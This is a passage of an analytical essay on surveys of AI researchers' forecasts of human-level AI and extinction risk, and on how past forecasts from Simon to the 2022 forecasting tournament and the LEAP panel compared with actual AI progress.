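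Some respondents seem not to have thought very hard about their answers. About 18% of respondents, or some 30 people, ticked a box saying that no method will ever contribute to HLMI. Yet only seven people answered "never" when asked for the year when HLMI would have a 50% chance of existing. So more than twenty of those who ticked the box either skipped the question about the year or gave a date.

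The AI Impacts surveys have much larger and more mainstream samples. In 2016 the group wrote to 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied (22%). In 2022 it contacted a random half of the authors at the same two conferences and got 738 replies (17%). In 2023 it added four more conferences and journals, offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes, and got 2,778 replies (15%). Grace and colleagues give these combined forecasts:

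| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. The wider sample does not seem to explain the jump, because respondents from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. (Projects such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel avoid this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly.)

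Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts for 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average shift of one year. Respondents expected most of these tasks within about a decade, which left less room for change, but the shift was also proportionally smaller than the one for HLMI. This may be because ChatGPT changed researchers' general impression of where AI was heading more than their view of any particular problem.

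Grace and colleagues found that neither citations nor years in the field had a significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. If skill at AI research carried over to forecasting, one might expect the most experienced researchers to answer differently from beginners. Forecasts did vary with where people had studied, and those who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. Studying in Asia as an undergraduate seems unlikely to teach someone more about when HLMI will arrive than twenty years of research would.

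Respondents also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Only 10% thought their own date for HLMI differed a lot from the typical AI researcher's, and 44% thought it did not differ much, but individual forecasts ranged from a few years away to never.

### How AI Impacts combines the answers

AI Impacts calculates the date 2047 in four steps, rather than taking it from one respondent or using the mean or median of a list of dates.

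1. Each respondent gives three points on a curve. Half of them name the number of years until HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half get fixed periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and give a probability for each.
2. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points. It uses the gamma distribution, which starts at zero today and can rise early or late, steeply or gradually.
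3. It averages the curves. For each future year, it adds up everyone's probability that HLMI will have arrived by then and divides by the number of people.
4. It finds the year in which this average reaches 50%.

In symbols, respondent i's curve is

Fᵢ(t) = [1 ÷ (Γ(k)θᵏ)] × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹e^(−x/θ) dx

where t is the number of years from now, k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it over a longer or shorter period, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability equal 1. Each respondent has their own k and θ. With N respondents, the combined curve is F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)] ÷ N.

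Suppose three respondents give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 100 years respectively. For simplicity, let k equal 1 for all three, so that a respondent whose 50% date is m years away has the curve F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). After 23 years the curves are at about 80%, 55% and 15%, which average to 50%. The combined forecast's 50% date is therefore 23 years away, while the mean of the three individual dates is 43 years away and the median is 20.

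Now suppose the third person says "never". AI Impacts would enter this as 100 million years, which makes that person's curve practically zero for any date of interest. The combined forecast rises from 23 years to 29, while an ordinary mean would rise to over 33 million years. The main advantage of averaging the curves is that extreme answers count but cannot dominate the result.

A combined 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 may differ from what a typical researcher estimated, since the same figure would result if one respondent in ten were certain of HLMI by then and the other nine ruled it out. Some respondents to the 2016 survey were close to these extremes. Alexander noted that several were practically certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it a 20% chance or less by 2100.

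A gamma curve also has to reach 100% eventually. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that HLMI is impossible can't express that view in three points, so their doubt appears in the fitted curve as a delay. This probably matters little for a date like 2047, but it makes the far end of the combined curve hard to interpret.

### Two wordings, seventy years apart

In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task better than people, by 2047. They gave a 50% chance of full automation of labour, which covers every occupation, by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation.

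The gap between the forecast dates for "tasks" and "occupations" was 77 years in 2016, 104 years in 2022 and 69 years in 2023. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to one question or the other, so differences between the respondents cannot explain the gap. In 2023, the choice between the two words changed the forecast date five times as much as all developments in AI since the previous survey.

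A smaller framing effect comes from how respondents were asked for their three points. Those who named years for fixed probabilities put the 50% date for HLMI in 2040, 17 years away. Those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it in 2057, 34 years away. Both are ways of asking for the same curve, and neither is obviously better. AI Impacts gives them equal weight, so the published date depends partly on that weighting.

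Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the larger gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have estimated when companies would replace their workers, although the instructions were to consider only whether doing so was feasible.

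The order of the questions may matter too. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may remind people of difficulties they overlook when asked about "every task". Alexander suggested something similar about the 2016 results, in which AI researchers predicted that their own job would take about 80 years to automate, longer than any other on the list. He thought they might know how complicated their own work is but underestimate work they have never tried, such as writing a bestseller.

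This explanation would make the full automation dates the more careful ones, but it would not make the answers consistent. In 2023 respondents dated the automation of surgeons and AI researchers later than HLMI, which includes everything those people do. They also expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics (AI has since done so, more than two decades earlier than they forecast) but only 24 years to do every task. Only about 250 people answered each task question, so that three-year difference could be chance, but the 69-year difference between the dates for HLMI and full automation is too large to be.

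These results are evidence that AI researchers as a group lack expertise on when machines will outperform people. If they had good grounds for a date, their answer should stay roughly the same when the wording changes. Since it moves by seventy years, they are probably constructing it on the spot. Individual researchers didn't necessarily contradict themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. But an outsider who wants to defer to the group has to choose between its dates, and the researchers' knowledge of AI doesn't help with that choice.

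Grace and colleagues reply that respondents may take the two questions to be about different events, in which case some of the gap is a real difference between their forecasts for those events. As a third method, they asked researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If a quarter of the distance took five years, the whole distance would take twenty at the same pace. The median projection was 19 years, close to the HLMI forecast and far below the 93 years for full automation. This mildly supports the earlier date, though an area such as speech recognition can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

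The surveys can measure changes in opinion even if they can't predict dates. AI Impacts used nearly the same wording in 2022 and 2023, so any distortion should be about the same in both years. Forecasts for both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation moved earlier. Even the 2023 wording that produced later forecasts for HLMI gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. It is safe to conclude that AI researchers came to expect these things sooner, but not that they expect them in 2047.

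### Extinction and other outcomes

Müller and Bostrom asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist and to divide 100% among five outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. On average, they gave 18% to an extremely bad outcome, described in the questionnaire as an existential catastrophe. The average again varied by sample, with the AGI attendees giving 24% and the most cited authors 8%.

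AI Impacts has asked almost the same question, with human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023 the median probability respondents gave to such an outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Most AI researchers surveyed think both very good and very bad outcomes are possible, so it would be misleading to use these numbers to divide them into optimists and pessimists.

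Each respondent also got one of three more direct questions. All three concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so a future in which people survive but lose control for good would count as well. Grace and colleagues report these answers:

| What the respondent gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
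| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes this outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause this outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities, so a journalist can report the same 1,321 answers as a 5% risk (the median) or a 16% risk (the mean).

The answers in the middle row are too high compared with those in the top row. Extinction from losing control of an advanced AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy, and it tends to happen when extra detail makes a story easier to imagine. The two groups were random and fairly large, so the difference in the means is unlikely to be due to chance.

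Other people's answers about small risks are even less stable. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. The estimates differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included examples of other unlikely events. AI researchers may be less easily swayed because they work with numbers, but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

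Respondents who had thought more about the subject were more worried. On the direct questions, those who had thought a lot about extinction from AI gave a median of 9%, and those who had thought little gave 5%. Grace and colleagues also report a much larger difference on the general question about outcomes, where 71% of people who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of more than 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The smaller difference is safer to quote, because the larger one is hard to reconcile with the survey's overall result, in which only 38% of respondents gave such an outcome a chance of 10% or more.

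Neither figure shows whether thinking about AI risk makes people's views more accurate. Grace and colleagues point out that people may think a lot about a danger because it already worries them. Critics raise the same selection effect when they compare safety specialists with philosophers of religion, and it could also occur among ordinary AI researchers. A one-time survey cannot show whether the worry or the thinking came first. That would require surveying the same people before and after they studied the arguments.

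### Who answers and who stays away

In the 2023 survey, 85% of the people invited did not reply, and their answers could have changed the result substantially. Of those who did reply, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If only 10% of the non-respondents would have done the same, the figure for everyone invited would be about 14% (0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 10%).

Grace and colleagues took several steps to limit and check for nonresponse bias. The invitation said only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, and a trial showed that payment raised the response rate substantially. They also looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. People working in industry were 61% as common among those who replied, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. But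 most of these characteristics had little to do with people's forecasts, so correcting for them would not change the results much.

These checks can detect only bias connected with things like gender and citations. They would miss people who stayed away because they thought the whole exercise was silly. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to take part in Müller and Bostrom's survey, calling it biased and any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 other non-respondents to answer and got three replies. Two were from highly cited authors, who expected HLMI earlier than their group's average. If sceptics were staying away, one would expect later dates. But three people are far too few to settle the matter, and the 25 who still didn't answer may agree with Dreyfus.

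Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected criticisms of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, similarly declined to answer after reading the questions. He thought many of them took the perspective of people who expect AI to destroy humanity, and he objected in particular to those that told respondents to assume HLMI would be built. He also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully.

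Dietterich's first point has some merit, because asking about extinction suggests that it is worth asking about. The assumption of HLMI probably mattered less, since the three direct questions about extinction did not include it and the answers were at least as high. His doubt about careful analysis is harder to dismiss, given the conjunction fallacy and the gap between tasks and occupations.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted answering the survey and complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His complaint about clarity is reasonable, but it does not show that the vagueness led respondents to overestimate the risk. When AI Impacts named a cause, the loss of human control, the median estimate doubled.

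Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected to the sample because AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences and she thought busy senior researchers would ignore the invitation, as she had. Senior researchers did reply less often, but 59% of respondents with more than 1,000 citations gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Leaving out the ethics conferences is a more serious problem, since researchers there tend to care more about present harms.

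Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has made AI risk one of its priorities. Katja Grace, who leads the research at AI Impacts, answered that her colleagues hold more varied views than people assume and that she has written at length against the case for extinction risk from AI. She also said that the question of whether researchers see an existential risk deserves at least one survey. Funders can influence which questions a group asks, and these questions reflect the funders' interests. But AI Impacts has published its questions and anonymised data, so sceptics can check them for distortion.

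### Newer surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed AI researchers but deliberately did not ask them for predictions. Their paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argues that surveys like those of AI Impacts treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. The group invited 99,516 people who had published AI-related papers, offered no payment, and analysed 4,260 responses. The response rate was 7.6%, half that of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The results came out in March 2026, but the answers date from June and July 2024, so they do not reflect later developments in AI.

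The survey included the open-ended question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories, with up to three categories per answer. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the effect on jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology rather than a potential superintelligence.

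The 3% figure for existential risk depends on how answers are categorized. Alignment and control (4%), advanced AI (2%) and human disempowerment (1%) were counted separately. Together, the four categories come to about 10%, or somewhat less because some answers fell into more than one. That would put worries about powerful AI close to the top of the list, though well short of a majority.

The figure is also consistent with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The two surveys agree quite well. When AI Impacts asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved, the spread of false information came first, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern.

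The conclusion about superintelligence goes further than the evidence, because people's greatest worry is a poor guide to what they expect. In the same survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The survey did not define AGI, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind. Only 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not think it inevitable. Many researchers apparently expect very capable machines but do not consider extinction their greatest worry.

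O'Donovan and colleagues also describe a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Sceptics can fairly cite this against the view that building bigger models will be enough. It is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, since a member could expect a new approach to succeed within a few years.

Safety specialists give much earlier and more uniform dates for AGI than AI researchers in general. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential security surveyed leading figures in AI safety and related fields, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. Asked when AGI would have a 50% chance of existing, the middle half gave years between about 2032 and 2037. Some of the difference from the 2023 AI Impacts survey must come from the extra two years of progress, and the definitions also differ.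 But selection probably explains much of it. Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to spend a career on its dangers, and researchers who worry about present harms often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend such a summit. The close agreement among the 59 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a random sample of AI researchers.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. When AI Impacts asked researchers in 2023 which speed of progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower and 38% chose faster. Opinion may well have shifted towards caution, but the two questions are too different to measure any shift. Support for a slowdown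 also doesn't show what researchers think about superintelligence, because they might want to protect jobs or give governments time to deal with misuse.

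## How past forecasts have turned out

Computer scientists have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, so many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. An outsider deciding whom to believe needs to know how accurate those forecasts were and whether anyone else did better.

### Early optimism and the Lighthill report

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had helped to write one of the first AI programs, made several ten-year forecasts in 1957, including that a computer would become world chess champion and that one would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years late. On a generous reading, the theorem forecast came true in 1996, when a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question that had been open for about sixty years.

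In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. That is close to what surveys now call full automation of labour, and it still has not happened. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Few people at the time knew more about AI than Simon and Minsky, and their forecasts were wrong by decades.

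Britain's Science Research Council then asked for an outside opinion from James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician best known for his work on fluid flow. His report, which the council published in 1973, concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion, meaning that the number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with every step. A chess position allows about 30 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means checking 30⁶, or about 730 million, sequences. Lighthill saw a future for industrial automation and computer models of the brain, but not for general-purpose robots. Donald Michie and others argued against him in a televised debate, but the government cut funding for AI at most British universities.

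Lighthill and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, both outsiders, were right about the AI methods of their time but underestimated later ones. Lighthill's view of the 1970s was more accurate than the insiders', but his doubts about the longer term have held up poorly, because researchers later built programs that learn which possibilities are worth searching. Dreyfus attacked the field's promises in 1965, mostly with good reason, but he also mocked its chess programs, and one of them beat him in 1967.

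### Experts compared with everyone else

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for a general pattern in 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that MIRI had collected under its earlier name. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of these to a single year and compared the predictions of people with relevant expertise to those of people without it, such as journalists and novelists.

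Armstrong and Sotala found no clear difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts. The experts contradicted one another as much as the non-experts did, and both groups' predictions resembled older ones that had already failed. More than a third of all the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date of writing. That is near enough to interest readers and far enough away that few of them will remember the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found no support for it.

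Past forecasts are weaker evidence against experts than they may seem. Human-level AI did not exist in 2012, so Armstrong and Sotala could compare the dates people gave but could score only those that had passed. A 2012 prediction that AI was 15 to 25 years away meant 2027 to 2037, which no longer looks foolish. People also tend to publish predictions when they have something striking to say. AI Impacts later corrected the data and found that AGI researchers gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. Counting them all as experts hides this difference.

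### The 2022 tournament

A fairer test would be to ask both groups the same questions and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, did this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 169 people answered up to 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. About half were superforecasters and about half were specialists in one of the subjects.

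The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of specialists. The organisers then combined the teams, and finally showed each combined team another team's written arguments. They offered prizes for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked for decades, so on distant questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

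*Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the typical specialist gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the typical superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI specialists and 0.38% among superforecasters, an eightfold difference that hardly narrowed after months of argument.

The specialists were not a random sample. About half of them dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters. Roughly four in ten specialists had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with one in ten superforecasters. This may have raised the specialists' figure. But the median estimates in the AI Impacts surveys, whose respondents are much closer to the mainstream, were 5% to 10% for a somewhat broader outcome, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

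By the middle of 2025 the answers to 38 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
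| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

In July 2025 a Google DeepMind system scored 35 out of 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. That was enough for a gold medal. Both groups had thought this very unlikely, but the specialists had given it almost four times the probability the other group did.

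One measure of the specialists' advantage is their probability for each result divided by the superforecasters', which gives ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. Only if the four results were independent could these be multiplied, to favour the specialists' view of AI by about 65 to 1. The results are far from independent, because all four came from language models improving faster than expected, and anyone who foresaw that would have done well on the whole list. It is safer to treat the list as one or two observations, which favour the specialists by perhaps 2 or 4 to 1, or a little more.

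Specialists' forecasts about climate technology were less accurate than superforecasters'. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and specialists expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million. Specialists also expected faster change than superforecasters in AI, where this made their forecasts more accurate. They may simply be too optimistic about the technologies they study, and AI may be the case where their optimism turned out to be right.

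Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists in their own field were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. If the public's skill varied as much as the participants' did, the typical participant would have ranked above about 97% of the public. But individual participants did not beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing will change or extending the current trend. The institute points out that many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about things that change slowly. A no-change rule would have done badly on AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

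### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a fixed panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, compares the answers of more than 330 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, some of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, and a company called Good Judgment certified the others.

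LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) uses "expert" broadly. Its experts were 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 staff of policy think tanks, so fewer than a quarter were computer scientists. The panel is therefore a poor guide to AI researchers' opinions, but it is useful for comparing them with other educated people. In the first three surveys the four professions gave much the same forecasts, so knowing how to build AI seems to have made little difference to what people expected from it. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, where chance alone would produce about 20.

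The public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of comparisons and more in 21%. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts, and where they differed, they tended to expect less.

That last difference has since shrunk. In April and May 2026 the panel again rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the ratings of people who answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed. Superforecasters moved their ratings about twice as far as experts did, in the direction events had gone.

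The same survey asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a very good professional (better than 90% of colleagues) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if they did. Superforecasters said 2047.

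The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. For an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must be 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts put the conditional 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so the date with an overall 50% chance is around 2057. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

### The dispute over three scenarios

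LEAP's first survey described three possible states of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, but it rarely solves hard problems in new ways. In the rapid scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, does years of research in days and finds cures for cancer. A moderate scenario lies between them. The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%.

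Critics noticed that the survey had asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched reality, so nobody had given those probabilities. A share of votes is different from a probability. For example, a candidate who expects 55% of the vote in an election may be almost certain to win.

Suppose three people forecast what share of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The first is sure that the panel will be split, with 23% choosing it, and answers 23%. The second thinks there is a 23% chance of an intelligence explosion so obvious that everyone would choose the rapid scenario, and is certain that otherwise no one would, so this person's average expectation is also 23%. The third gives the same explosion a 51% chance and answers 100%, because that is the most likely vote. Readers can't work out the underlying probabilities from these answers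 alone.

The institute asked experts to predict a panel's vote because no official statistic will show which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be scored. One of the report's authors defended treating the predicted vote as a kind of probability but agreed that the wording needed a qualification. By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The critics were right about the wording, and the institute deserves credit for changing a headline result.

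Critics also complained that the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option. The author replied that people who expected even less could still choose it as the closest match. Some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, while one critic thought it described something close to AGI, so people disagreed even about what AI could do in 2025. The scenario was too cautious at least in mathematics, where AI was solving famous problems in new ways four years before the scenario's date.

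### Forecasts against results in 2025 and 2026

Many AI forecasts were out of date within months. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes a survey that asked for forecasts of AI scores on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was already out of date at the end of 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model scored 24%.

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with the results. Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, sits on the LEAP panel and had argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030. He therefore has some interest in showing that sceptics were wrong, but he also reports his own misses. The table combines his figures with the institute's:

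| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% at the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, on hard programming problems | 23% at the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, measured in human working time | 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 (median LEAP expert) | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
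| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% at the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic combined | $90 billion at the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most of the panel's but still too low. The forecast for software tasks was almost out of date before the survey closed. LEAP ran the survey from 20 April to 11 May, and the best published result was an hour and a half until a new Anthropic model doubled it on 8 May.

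In Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He suggests that what the company heads promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months. Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

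AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reflects less well on the optimists. The website grades prominent predictions, and of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.

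The two verdicts differ partly because the website gives no credit for being nearly right. It counts Amodei's failed forecast as a miss, but Todd would call it late, because AI was writing over 80% of Anthropic's own code by May 2026. Hinton's forecast fits Todd's rule much less well, since hospitals still employ radiologists ten years after he made it. The website also picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, and five are too few to rank anyone.

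Todd's ranking has a similar weakness. Nearly all the results come from one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually expects rapid change, including Simon, would have looked skilled.

### An open problem in mathematics

One question from the AI Impacts surveys now has a clear answer. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked when AI would be able to solve long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2050. AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 with more than 1,000 researchers, and according to Todd the date moved to about 2054.

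In September 2026, less than two years after that second survey, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium problems. It concerns the equations for fluid flow, which was Lighthill's subject. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved it, though formal validation could take several years. The survey question has an answer even without that result, because AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October. In November, as Williams notes, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium problem.

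The 2023 forecast of 2050 was therefore about 24 years too late. The error may be slightly larger, because the survey defined a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could make AI do it in less than a year if it chose to. By that definition, the task may have become feasible as early as late 2025.

A good forecaster can give a 50% date and still put some probability on a much earlier one. AI Impacts fits gamma curves to the answers, and we can use such curves to estimate the probability these researchers put on the first three years. The simplest curve (k = 1) with an even chance at 27 years gives 1 − 2^(−3/27), or about 7%. A curve that rises more slowly at first (k = 2) gives about 1.5%. The real forecast averages many people's curves, so a few respondents who expected an early solution could raise the figure. Even so, the result was probably about as surprising to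 these researchers as the Olympiad medal was to the tournament's participants.

Other people did not do much better. In August and September 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and a quarter said 81% or more. Todd's estimate was 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted in 2025 what would happen. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known sceptic, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". One correct prediction doesn't show that Schmidt is a skilled forecaster, because when thousands of people make predictions, a few will be right by luck.

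It would be odd to trust these researchers to the nearest decade on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) when they missed a change that was less than three years away. Solving hard problems is also close to the core of their work. Still, this was the most dramatic miss among the survey's 39 tasks, so singling it out makes the survey look worse than it was, and many respondents knew little about research mathematics.

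### Too early and too late

AI researchers have also predicted some advances far too early. In the 2016 AI Impacts survey, respondents predicted that machines would be able to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant in about six years, but ten years later they still can't. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do all human work was at least four decades too early.

Errors in both directions are not bad in themselves. An unbiased forecaster will be too early about as often as too late. The trouble here is that the errors are so large, and that the direction is so hard to know in advance. Statisticians split the average squared error of a set of forecasts into two parts:

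average squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average error, and the variance measures how widely the errors scatter around it. An outsider who knows the bias can remove it. If AI researchers' forecasts were always twenty years too early, adding twenty years to each date would make them accurate. But their forecasts were more than forty years too early in 1965 and 24 years too late in 2023, so no single adjustment would correct both.

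Researchers' forecasting errors only partly fit a pattern of expecting physical skills too soon and abstract reasoning too late. If the pattern were consistent, one could adjust each kind of forecast separately. It fits the forecasts about laundry and the Millennium problems quite well, but Simon and Newell were too early about chess and theorems, which are abstract. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than to make them match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. Researchers who had known this for decades still made the mistakes it might have prevented.

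Simon had only a few years of progress to go on, while the researchers who answered the 2023 survey had decades of measurements, so the recent errors should count for more than the old ones. Most of the recent forecasts that were wrong about what AI can do on a computer gave dates that were too late, so it might be right to move every date forward. But researchers in the 1960s had also just seen progress beat expectations, and a forecast based on the latest surprise can fail when the pace changes.

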